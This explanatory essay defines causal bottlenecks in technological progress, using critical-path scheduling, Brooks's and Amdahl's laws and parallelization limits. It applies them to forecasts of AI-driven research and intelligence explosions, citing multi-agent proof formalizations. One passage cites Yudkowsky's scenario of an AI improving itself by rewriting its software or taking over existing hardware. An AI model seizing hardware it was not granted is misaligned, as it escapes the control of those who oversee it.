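# Causal Bottlenecks and the Timing of Technological Progress

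## What a causal bottleneck is

A causal bottleneck is a step or input that an outcome requires and that delays the outcome if it is late. Suppose a new vaccine needs clinical trials and a factory before it can reach patients. If the trials run a year late and patients therefore get the vaccine a year late, the trials were a bottleneck. If the factory opens a year late but patients get the vaccine no later than they would have, because the trials were still running, the factory was necessary but not a bottleneck.

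People who forecast technology often appeal to bottlenecks, especially in disputes over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some argue that AI will change the world slowly because certain steps, such as building power lines or running physical experiments, cannot go much faster. Others argue that human research labor has always been the slow step, and that AI will soon remove that constraint. Judging either argument requires a fairly precise definition of a bottleneck.

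### The delay test

This definition can be used to test a step by working out how much later the outcome would arrive if the step were delayed by a year and everything else stayed fixed. If the outcome would also arrive a year later, the step is a bottleneck in time. If the outcome would arrive on the same date, the step has slack, which is the length of time it can be delayed without delaying the outcome. A step can also have some slack but less than a year. If it has four months, a year's delay to the step delays the outcome by eight months.

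For example, an outcome might depend on three steps. Step A takes 4 years. Step B takes 6 years and cannot start until A has finished, because it needs A's result. Step C takes 7 years and can start on the first day, because it needs nothing from A or B. The outcome needs both B and C, so it arrives after max(4 + 6, 7) = 10 years. A followed by B is the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the earliest finishing date, while C has 3 years of slack.

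| Change | Branch through A and B | Branch through C | Outcome arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| B slips by 1 year | 11 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| C slips by 1 year | 10 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| C slips by 4 years | 10 years | 11 years | 11 years |
| B takes 2 years instead of 6 | 6 years | 7 years | 7 years |

In the last row, B takes 4 years less, but the outcome comes only 3 years sooner because C is now the bottleneck. The branch through A and B has a year of slack, so speeding up B further would not bring the outcome any sooner.

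*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) sets out this arithmetic for engineering projects at the chemical company DuPont. The method works forward through the diagram to find the earliest time each step can start, then backward from the finishing date to find the latest time each can end. A step's slack, which Kelley and Walker called float, is its latest end minus its earliest start and its duration. For C that is 10 − 0 − 7 = 3 years, and for B it is 10 − 4 − 6 = 0. A step with no slack is "critical", and delaying it delays completion by a similar amount.

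In Kelley and Walker's first live test, on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Of 156 design and delivery items, only seven were critical, and DuPont's ordinary schedulers had left three of those seven off their own list. The calculation suggested that by hurrying only the critical jobs, the company could finish two months early at no extra cost, and another two months early for 1% more in direct costs. DuPont did not run the site by this schedule, so these savings were never realized. Kelley and Walker also noticed that as a manager keeps shortening the schedule, more jobs become critical and each further month saved costs more than the last.

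Any delay to B delays the outcome by the same amount, but speeding B up can bring the outcome forward by at most 3 years, because C then determines when it arrives. If C took 10 years instead, the two branches would finish together. Every step would then be a bottleneck by the delay test, yet shortening B alone would gain nothing. Anyone who wants the outcome sooner therefore has to consider the slack on the parallel branches as well as the critical path.

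Real steps also have uncertain lengths. Kelley and Walker thought it was hard even to define how critical a job is when its duration is a matter of chance, and called the difficulty partly philosophical. Suppose that in the example C takes either 7 or 12 years, with even odds. Its average is 9.5 years, so a planner who works with averages will leave C off the critical path and expect the outcome after 10 years. But the outcome arrives after 10 years half the time and after 12 years the other half, which averages 11. B and C are each the bottleneck half the time, and delaying either one by a year delays the outcome by half a year on average. When nobody knows how long research will take, we can usually say only that a step has some probability of being the bottleneck.

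### Whether an outcome comes and when it comes

Without C, the outcome in the example would never happen, so C is as necessary as B and is also a cause in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the usual philosophical account, in which a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. The idea of a bottleneck concerns when an effect happens rather than whether it does.

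Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, came to think that a theory of causation needs both. In his example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore affected when the bottle shattered, but not whether it did. Lewis defined influence as a pattern in which changes to whether, when and how one event happens go with changes to whether, when and how another happens. He compared finding such patterns to exploring an unfamiliar machine, where you "wiggle first one bit and then another" and watch what else moves. The delay test is a narrow version of this, in which we change only the date of a step and watch only the date of the outcome.

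The claim "we cannot have this technology without X" therefore means only that X is necessary. To show that X determines when the technology arrives, one also has to show that everything else the technology needs will be ready before X.

### Slow steps, scarce inputs and missing inventions

The word bottleneck covers at least three different things.

One kind of bottleneck is a step that takes time. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that new transmission lines and grid connections for data centers can take years. A company that has the land, chips and money may still have to wait. The diagram can show such a step as a duration, and one remedy is to start it earlier.

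A bottleneck can also be an input in short supply. *Theory of constraints* (Blackstone, 2001), a review of the school of factory management founded by Eliyahu Goldratt, gives the example of a production line with six stations whose capacities are 15, 12, 18, 10, 14 and 15 widgets an hour. The line makes 10 an hour, the rate of its slowest station. Stratechi's *Theory of Constraints* quotes Goldratt's rule, from his novel *The Goal*, that an hour lost at a bottleneck is an hour lost to the whole system, while an hour saved anywhere else is worthless. The slowest station's rate determines how long an order takes, so 10,000 widgets take about 1,000 hours. Doubling the capacity of that station to 20 an hour cuts the time to about 833 hours rather than 500, because the station that makes 12 an hour is then the slowest. Money helps directly with this kind of bottleneck, since the owner can buy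 another machine.

The last is a prerequisite that nobody has invented yet. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), summarizing economists' work on uneven technical progress, gives the rechargeable battery as an example. For more than a hundred years the best one available was the lead-acid battery, which charged slowly and stored little energy for its weight or size, and it remained a bottleneck until the 1970s. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, bulky, fragile vacuum tubes and slow mechanical switches held back radios, transmitters and early computers through the 1950s, until the transistor replaced them. A planner in 1940 could not have estimated how long it would take to invent the transistor. Because no one can look up such a figure, missing inventions are the hardest bottlenecks to reason about and the ones people can most easily argue about.

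Actual cases mix these. In one of Kelley and Walker's projects, the schedule turned out to need 27 mechanics, but only 8 were available. Spreading the work among those 8 turned the shortage into a longer step and lengthened the critical path by about 20%. Nintil's *2021 Bottlenecks in Science and Technology Workshop* counts cultural and institutional bottlenecks alongside technical ones and notes that they are often entangled. Building a power line, for example, requires both construction crews and permits.

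### A bottleneck for what, and at what moment

Goldratt defined a constraint as anything that limits a system's performance "relative to its goal". Blackstone adds that a constraint must actually limit the system, whereas in ordinary mathematical usage it may only potentially do so. Both conditions also apply to timing. If another outcome needs only step C, then C is its bottleneck and B is irrelevant to it, even though neither step has changed.

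Which factor is the bottleneck depends on the moment as much as on the goal. Customers of Blackstone's production line will at first buy only 8 widgets an hour, so demand is the constraint, and making the machines more efficient is wasted effort. When the firm hires a salesperson, demand rises to 12 an hour and the slowest machine becomes the constraint, so hiring more salespeople no longer helps.

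Commentary on AI data centers in 2026 shows the same movement. In June, Hilotin's *AI’s biggest bottleneck is no longer chips — it is electricity* described a shift from one scarce input to another. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026), published the same month, distinguished between generating electricity and delivering it. Gillett uses the example of Stargate, a computing campus under construction in Abilene, Texas, which is expected to draw 1.2 gigawatts at peak, as much as 313,000 typical American family homes. The site cannot run without electricity, but Gillett argues that the United States has enough for its data centers and that the difficulty is getting it to them. If he is right, generation is a necessary condition with slack, delivery is the bottleneck, and a new power station in the wrong place would not get any data center running sooner.

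By October, the bank Goldman Sachs was warning that the grid was becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. Mills (2026) reported the warning under a much stronger headline, *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*. Identifying the bottleneck now requires comparing present delays, but calling power the bottleneck forever requires a forecast that nothing else, whether chips, money, ideas or customers, will ever run later than power does. The production line is a reason for caution about such forecasts, because relieving one constraint there exposed the next.

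### Other names for the same idea, and another idea with the same name

"Causal bottleneck" has no fixed technical meaning. Statisticians use it quite differently, for a narrowing of information rather than a cause of delay. In *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models*, Bing, Wahl and Runge (2026) use it to mean a small summary through which a complicated cause acts on its effect. For example, West African rainfall may depend on the Pacific Ocean only through whether the ocean is in an El Niño or a La Niña phase, so the full map of sea temperatures would add no further information about rainfall.

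Chemists come closer with the rate-limiting step of a reaction. IUPAC, the international union that standardizes chemical terms, prefers "rate-controlling" and applies it to the step whose rate constant most strongly affects the overall rate. Control is then a matter of degree, and one can measure it as the percentage change in the overall rate for a 1% change in one step's rate constant. In the A-B-C example, taking 1% off B shortens the wait by 0.6%, taking 1% off A shortens it by 0.4%, and taking 1% off C does nothing. A and B are equally critical by the delay test, but shortening B by a given percentage saves more time. IUPAC's companion entry, *rate-determining step (rate-limiting step)*, warns of a "considerable danger of confusion" because some writers reserve the term for a slow first step followed by fast ones.

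Historians of technology use Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a lagging component that holds back a whole system. For example, the short range of direct current held back Edison's electric network. Economists use "weak links" for essential production tasks that improve slowly. Writers on AI use "serial depth" for the number of steps that must happen in sequence because each needs the result of the one before.

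### What people want to know

Arguments about bottlenecks in AI use a few other terms. A transformative technology is one that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Automated research is research in which AI systems do the work that human scientists and engineers do now. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, so that progress accelerates. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) opens with a 1965 passage in which the statistician I. J. Good described this loop. Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design still better machines.

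The simplest use of bottlenecks is to estimate when a technology will arrive. If we know the steps, their order and how long each takes, the critical path gives the earliest possible date. People who disagree about the date are then disagreeing about which steps are needed and how long they take.

People also want to know how abruptly advanced AI will arrive. Yudkowsky sketches three possibilities for machines that improve themselves. In the first, each gain requires exponentially more computing power than the last, and the process fizzles out. In the second, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In the third, an AI system improves itself very quickly because it can rewrite its own software or take over existing hardware "without the need to build new chip factories first". The third possibility therefore depends on whether chip factories are a bottleneck. If every round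 of improvement required a new factory, even a very capable system could improve no faster than factories could be built.

A government or a foundation that wants to bring an outcome sooner can usually advance one step at a time. Nobody can produce the burst of effort described in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), which leaves all kinds of progress a year ahead of where they would have been. In the A-B-C example, shortening B by a year brings the outcome a year closer, but shortening C by a year, which may cost just as much, doesn't bring it any closer.

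## Steps that must follow one another

In the example with steps A, B and C, hiring more people for step B might shorten it, but B still could not start until A had produced its result. Much research works this way. Scientists cannot analyze an experiment before someone runs it, or build on an idea that nobody has had. A laboratory that hires ten times as many researchers may therefore speed up by much less than ten times.

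Forecasts of AI depend heavily on how much research can be done in parallel. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, its owner can copy it, so the number of researchers could grow far faster than universities can train people. The copies will speed up progress if research divides easily, but if most of it has to happen in sequence, they will spend their time waiting for one another or repeating one another's work.

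### Time as serial depth

Yudkowsky treats time as an economic resource. He defines it as "the ability for events to happen one after another" and calls this serial causal depth. Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody else had discovered electricity and told them about it, or invent the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine. In his view, the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because of a long series of discoveries like these, which would have been much harder to make in parallel.

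Yudkowsky finds the same pattern at Intel, the chip maker. Intel never doubled its research staff to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast, although it could have done so with some strain. He infers that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on ones it was still making. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

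A human neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything the brain does in a second or so takes at most about a hundred steps in sequence. Neuroscientists call this the hundred-step rule. Billions of neurons can take part, but they have to work in parallel. A computer processor of 2013 could carry out about 10¹⁴ operations one after another in a day. This shows that machines can run through long chains of dependent steps quickly, but not that they think faster than people, because each operation is very simple.

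This is why a faster mind can be worth more than an additional one. Suppose a research program has twelve steps, each of which takes one person a month of thought and needs the result of the step before. Someone who thinks twice as fast finishes in six months. Adding a second person of ordinary speed helps only if the two can split a step. Otherwise, the program still takes a year. Yudkowsky also notes that most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep. He takes this as a sign that human thought, rather than equipment, limits the speed of progress in most fields.

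He thinks human science shows the same thing on a large scale, and that an extra decade helps it much more than extra scientists do. There were far more scientists in 1970–2010 than in 1930–1970, but he sees no matching increase in how much changed. He admits this is an impression from someone far outside most of these fields.

Yudkowsky's other evidence is a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team", with about five thousand people voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have individually, but Kasparov won after four months. Working in parallel therefore helped the team, though much less than its size would suggest. Yudkowsky concedes that the example is weaker because Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions.

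This does not show that AI researchers would scale as badly. Science may scale poorly because each discovery depends on earlier ones, in which case copies of an AI system would face the same limit. But Yudkowsky thought the more likely causes were that people have to explain their thoughts in speech, that each of them needs years of schooling, and that scientific institutions work badly. A program could copy a skill in full from one instance to another. He also doubted that faster hardware would drive an intelligence explosion for long, because the serial speed of processors had hardly risen since 2004. He expected more from better algorithms, which would reduce the number of steps a thought requires.

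### Brooks's law

Yudkowsky quotes a software industry saying, "Nine women can't birth a baby in one month". It goes back to Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks proposed what is now called Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Simple arithmetic shows how the rule can hold. Suppose five programmers have ten programmer-months of work left, so they will finish in two months. Their manager adds five more people who don't know the program, and training them takes up everyone's first month. All ten then do the remaining work in one month, so the project still takes two months. If dividing up the work again takes another two programmer-months, the project takes 2.2 months.

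A larger team also has to spend more of its time communicating. Five people form 10 pairs who might need to talk to each other, ten form 45, and fifty form 1,225. The number of pairs among n people is n(n − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the team's size. In the online discussion of *New report*, Yudkowsky's post announcing his paper, one commenter guessed that teams of up to about five people scale fairly well and that returns fall off badly in the hundreds and thousands. Another pointed out that a new member of a five-thousand-person chess team would mostly consider moves that somebody had already considered.

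Brooks's law concerns projects that are already late. If a project had two years to run, the team would make up the month spent training new people. Copies of an AI system might not need the training, because each can start with all the information the original has. They would still have to divide the work and keep track of one another's results.

### The standard research equation

Economists usually put all of this into a single number. In a common model of research, the level of technology A improves at a rate

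dA/dt = θ × A^φ × S^λ

where S is research effort, for example the number of researchers. The constant θ sets the overall scale, and φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. The exponent λ describes how well research divides. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a version for AI companies in which effort combines researchers with research compute, and it calls λ a possible "parallelization penalty". When λ is 1 there is no penalty, and doubling effort doubles the pace. When λ is below 1, doubling effort multiplies the pace by 2^λ, which is less than 2.

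| λ | Pace with 2 times the effort | Pace with 10 times the effort | Pace with 1,000 times the effort | Effort needed for 10 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 5.6 times | 178 times | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 5.6 times | 10,000 times |

If λ is 0.5 and a team of constant size would need ten years to make an advance, a team ten times as large would need a little over three.

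Nobody knows the value of λ with much confidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that λ is hard to separate from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Over the long run, the model's growth rate of technology is λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers, where β (equal to 1 − φ in the equation above) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The paper assumes that the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%, so λ/β must be about 0.31. Both λ = 1 with β = 3.2 and λ = 0.5 with β = 1.6 give that ratio, so they fit the long-run growth rates equally well. But if the number of researchers suddenly increased tenfold, research would immediately go ten times as fast in the first case and about three times as fast in the second.

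The exponent λ may not be constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a growing population of AI researchers that takes on the most divisible tasks first. Each new group would then be left with work that is harder to divide, so λ would fall as the population grew.

### Trammell's ceiling

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks the problem lies in the standard equation itself, not just in the value of λ. As long as λ is above zero, the equation allows technology to advance at any speed, given enough researchers (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*).

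His example is a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity, which would take one team of engineers a year. With λ at 0.5, the equation implies that about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. Trammell argues that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this. They have to think of possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds, before the factory produces robots faster. An accurate simulator of the production line would help, because the engineers could then test many changes at once. Better robots might also rebuild the factory more quickly. The available tools therefore limit how much effort the project can use at any given moment, but that limit can rise as the tools improve.

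A related oddity of these models is that diminishing returns can never halt progress, however far technology has advanced. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) attributes this to the simple power-law formula. A power law that describes a tenfold change in effort well may still be badly misleading for a billionfold change.

The ceiling exists because ideas differ from ordinary goods. A company that doubles everything that goes into making cars can build a second identical factory and make at least twice as many. But two research teams that do identical work make the same discovery twice, and the second is nearly worthless. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results.

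Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". The factory simulator is one example, and he gives Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents as another. (An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor.) In his model, either raw inputs or parallelization technology limits effective research, whichever is scarcer. If current tools let a project use 1,000 researchers and it has 100, hiring more will help. If it has 10,000, the other 9,000 add nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks raw inputs have usually been scarcer, which would explain why economists could leave the ceiling out. Automated research could reverse this by making researchers abundant.

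The omission affects the usual argument for an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback from automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. In the conventional model that Trammell describes, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If algorithms have historically improved faster than the research inputs behind them, the loop should accelerate once AI does the research. Trammell's model also rules out an explosion if algorithms have improved more slowly than inputs. But if they have improved faster, the outcome in his model also depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves.

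If it improves at least as fast as the effective number of researchers, the ceiling never matters and the conventional prediction holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise forever.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a similar change of pace, which depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum length, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds reach that length after about nine years, and from then on there are twelve a year. If each round also multiplies capability by the same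 factor, growth is exponential from that point, which could still be extremely fast by historical standards.

Trammell traces the ceiling in AI research to two causes. One is the serial depth of experiments. Each stage of a training run uses the results of earlier stages, so more chips allow more runs at once but can shorten each run only so far. Researchers also can't try every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and just storing them would take a structure far larger than light could cross in the age of the universe.

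The other cause is coordination. A million AI researchers need a million different useful tasks, and they need to learn from one another's results. Trammell expects AI to be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records directly. Automation could therefore raise the ceiling in one large jump, but a population that kept growing fast enough could reach it again.

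AI could also speed up research without adding more copies. Each copy could become more intelligent, for instance, and choose better experiments. Copies could eventually be more varied than human scientists, though they are now much less varied, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He concludes only that parallelization helps determine whether and when an explosion happens. His argument that a ceiling exists is convincing, but he doesn't estimate how high it is, and a high enough ceiling would make no difference to any forecast people care about.

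### Growing teams of AI agents

To find out, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. The problem might be training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Experimenters would look for the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, then test whether better coordination tools move that point. Fixing the time helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem itself. In the longer paper behind this argument, he also suggests examining past improvements to NanoGPT. People could have found them all at once if they work independently of one another, but probably had to find them in order if they work only in combination.

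Several groups have run smaller experiments of this kind. The closest to Trammell's proposal is in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), which compared one agent with four working in parallel. The four did better on three of four tasks, including a 21% higher average best score on one optimization problem. They did no better on nanochat, another small language model, which is striking because that task was the most like AI research. But a comparison of one agent with four is weak evidence about how thousands would perform.

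Adding agents brings steeply diminishing returns when they work separately. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 independent agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Teams whose agents communicated kept improving for longer as agents were added. Between 10 and 20 agents, each additional one raised the teams' score by 1.27%, compared with 0.64% for independent agents. With 100 agents in all, splitting them into several medium-sized teams worked better than using one big team or 100 individuals.

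This is evidence that parallelization technology exists and that people can improve it. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its agents tried to speed up low-level programs for graphics chips. Agents that shared results and had specialized roles produced programs that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from independent agents. Sharing results without specialized roles worked less well.

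Extra agents can also make results worse. On one task in *AutoScientists* (2026), the two smallest teams beat the standard team of nine, and the largest team was not the best on any task. The paper says the value of extra agents depends partly on how easily the task divides, and advises using only as many as the available computing power can keep busy with experiments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) found that as organizations of agents grew, their code output grew more slowly than the number of agents and their public messages grew faster, which is consistent with Brooks's account of software teams. *Avalon-M1* also cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in which teams of one to a hundred agents worked for 24 hours. Scores rose with team size, but with diminishing returns.

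Adding agents helps more when each has its own equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controlled a robot, tested its own ideas for training that robot, and copied whatever worked for the others. Adding pairs of agents and robots sharply reduced the time needed to find a successful method.

None of these experiments locates Trammell's ceiling, and it is easy to rule it out by assumption when fitting a curve to the results. *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula for performance based on the number of agents and the time they have, and it matched the measurements closely. But the formula was set up so that performance must approach 100% as the number of agents grows without limit, even in a short time. Trammell disputes this assumption, and a close fit to teams of ordinary size cannot test it.

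### Two proofs that divided well

Some very large intellectual projects can be divided among many workers. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning they rewrote it in a language called Lean so that a computer could check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. According to Anthropic, it took 11 days, and the finished proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code.

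In early attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab research group helped build (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me kept a shared map of all the theorems and their dependencies, so an agent could look up what still needed proving. Prove2Me is parallelization technology in Trammell's sense, and the project could make little use of its agents without it.

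Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. Dependencies still caused trouble. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but on the fourth day another noticed that it relied on a major theorem by Kenneth Ribet, which was expected to take months. The agents finished the part of Ribet's theorem that they needed within the project's 11 days.

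In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) described how a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the result. The team took 30 hours, about a ninth of the original 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It was between ten and forty times as large as the original team, so adding agents seems to have brought good but diminishing returns. However, the agents also ran a newer model with different tools, and nobody can tell how much of the speed-up came from the team's size alone.

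The classification of finite simple groups was a bigger job. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry, and the original proof runs to about 15,000 pages written by roughly a hundred mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a complete Lean version in 24 days. The agents began with a plan of the whole proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents that plan as a map with about a hundred milestones.

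### Why known proofs divide better than open problems

Every theorem in a proof rests on earlier ones, but they don't have to be proved in that order, so the work can have less serial depth than the logic. Once somebody has stated a lemma precisely, one agent can prove it while another uses it to prove the next theorem, trusting that the first will succeed. Prove2Me made this easy by storing statements separately from their proofs. Agents put the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem at the top of the map on the first day and could then work on many levels below it at once.

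The original mathematicians could not work on all the parts of a proof at once, because they didn't yet know what the intermediate statements would be. In the classification of finite simple groups, Richard Brauer proposed in 1954 that mathematicians study the groups through their elements of order two. Walter Feit and John Thompson did not prove until 1963 that every non-abelian finite simple group has such elements, which showed that the strategy could cover all of them. An agent with a copy of the finished plan can start on the later parts without waiting for that theorem. Similarly, when a reviewer found a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, Wiles could not have divided the repair among a hundred assistants, because nobody knew what the missing pieces were. He spent a year on it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor, before he saw that an approach he had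 earlier discarded would fix it.

The pieces of a formalization are also easy to combine. Lean checks each one automatically, so agents can rely on each other's proofs without reading them. Agents can still waste effort trying to prove a false lemma, and in the Fermat project other agents usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it. In most research, it takes time and judgment to decide whether a result is right and whether it matters, and a larger team produces more results to judge.

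The contrast is not absolute. Axiom's agents and staff had to deal with 34 notable departures from the published proof, work around a problem in one argument, and prove a new result in group theory. Very large teams also sometimes solve open problems. OpenAI's models resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, and *Avalon-M1* reports that the successful group had around ten thousand agents working at the same time. Researchers gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents between groups, and passed on useful insights. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the run took four days and would have cost a customer several million dollars.

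So open research can sometimes make use of thousands of agents, at least where they can search in many directions and recognize a solution when they find one. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so it is unclear how much the number of agents helped. Speed may also have mattered. An agent that spends ten seconds on each reasoning step can take almost 35,000 consecutive steps in four days.

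## Steps that faster thinking does not shorten

Faster thinking shortens only the steps that consist of thinking. Long chains of dependent steps are less of an obstacle for an AI system that completes each thinking step in seconds, but its speed does not make cells in a dish divide faster or reduce the time researchers must follow patients in a trial to measure how long they survive.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the problem with a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The trip takes three hours, with two spent riding a horse to the store and back and one spent choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour. The whole trip takes 1 hour and 12 minutes, so it is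 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast.

### Amdahl's law

The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would speed it up less than people hoped. Call the original length of a process 1. Let p be the share of that time that can be accelerated, and let s be how many times faster it becomes. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the accelerated part takes p/s. The speed-up S is the old length divided by the new one:

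S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the shopping trip, p is 2/3 and s is 10, so S = 1/(0.333 + 0.067) = 2.5. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a company needs ten years to develop a drug, with four years of research and planning followed by six years of clinical trials. AI speeds up the research and planning but does not shorten the trials.

| Speed of thinking | Research and planning | Trials | Total | Overall speed-up |
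|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 2 times | 2 years | 6 years | 8 years | 1.25 |
| 10 times | 0.4 years | 6 years | 6.4 years | 1.56 |
| 100 times | 0.04 years | 6 years | 6.04 years | 1.66 |
| Unlimited | 0 years | 6 years | 6 years | 1.67 |

Doubling the speed of thought saves two years, but going from ten times as fast to infinitely fast saves less than five months. Faster thinking also makes shorter trials more valuable. Halving their length cuts the programme by 30% at ordinary thinking speed, from 10 years to 7, and by 47% when thinking is ten times as fast, from 6.4 years to 3.4.

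The formula assumes that thinking and trials never overlap. If the company can do its thinking while a trial is running, faster thinking saves no time. The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) cites John Gustafson's 1988 counterpoint that people can use extra capacity to do more work in the same time. A company with a hundred promising drugs could test them all at once. The trials would still take at least six years, but all hundred drugs would finish them together. The number of new drugs per year can therefore rise greatly while the wait for any particular drug hardly changes.

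### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) contains the best-known forecast of how far AI could speed up science. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what would limit science if intelligence were plentiful, as a shortage of planes limits an air force with plenty of pilots.

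He lists five factors. The outside world moves at its own speed, since cells take time to grow and experiments often have to be run one after another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many ideas. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose constraints through laws and habits. Finally, physical laws set limits, such as the speed of light.

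Forecasting a chaotic system is one task where intelligence may help little. If the errors in a forecast double every day, making the initial measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

Amodei expects most of these factors to matter less over time, since AI could help build a bigger particle accelerator or find ways to use cells for experiments that now require live animals. He predicts that AI will deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He argues that more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments. Many also came later than they could have.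 For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei thinks that most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one. Both would mean going at least a hundred times as fast, but a fixed delay imposed by experiments could explain the difference. Researchers have to repeat some experiments a minimum number of times, and each repetition takes a minimum time. If those delays add up to three years, adding laboratories cannot fit them into one year, but a ten-year period would still leave room for a great deal of parallel work.

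For medicine, the forecast depends heavily on how long clinical trials take. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the unaccelerated steps took no more than a tenth of the original time, and in the drug example they took 60%. Amodei expects the trials to shrink too. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect any benefit. He thinks a drug that works very well could get through in about a year. The ten-year programme would then take little more than a year, and a decade would have room for several rounds of improvement instead of the one that six-year trials would allow.

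Liang reaches a similar figure by considering a different bottleneck. He supposes that about 90% of scientific work is routine and that the other 10% is a chain of new insights, each of which requires understanding the results of the one before. By Amdahl's law, accelerating only the routine work could speed up science by at most a factor of ten. Liang says this yields exactly Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years for a century of progress.

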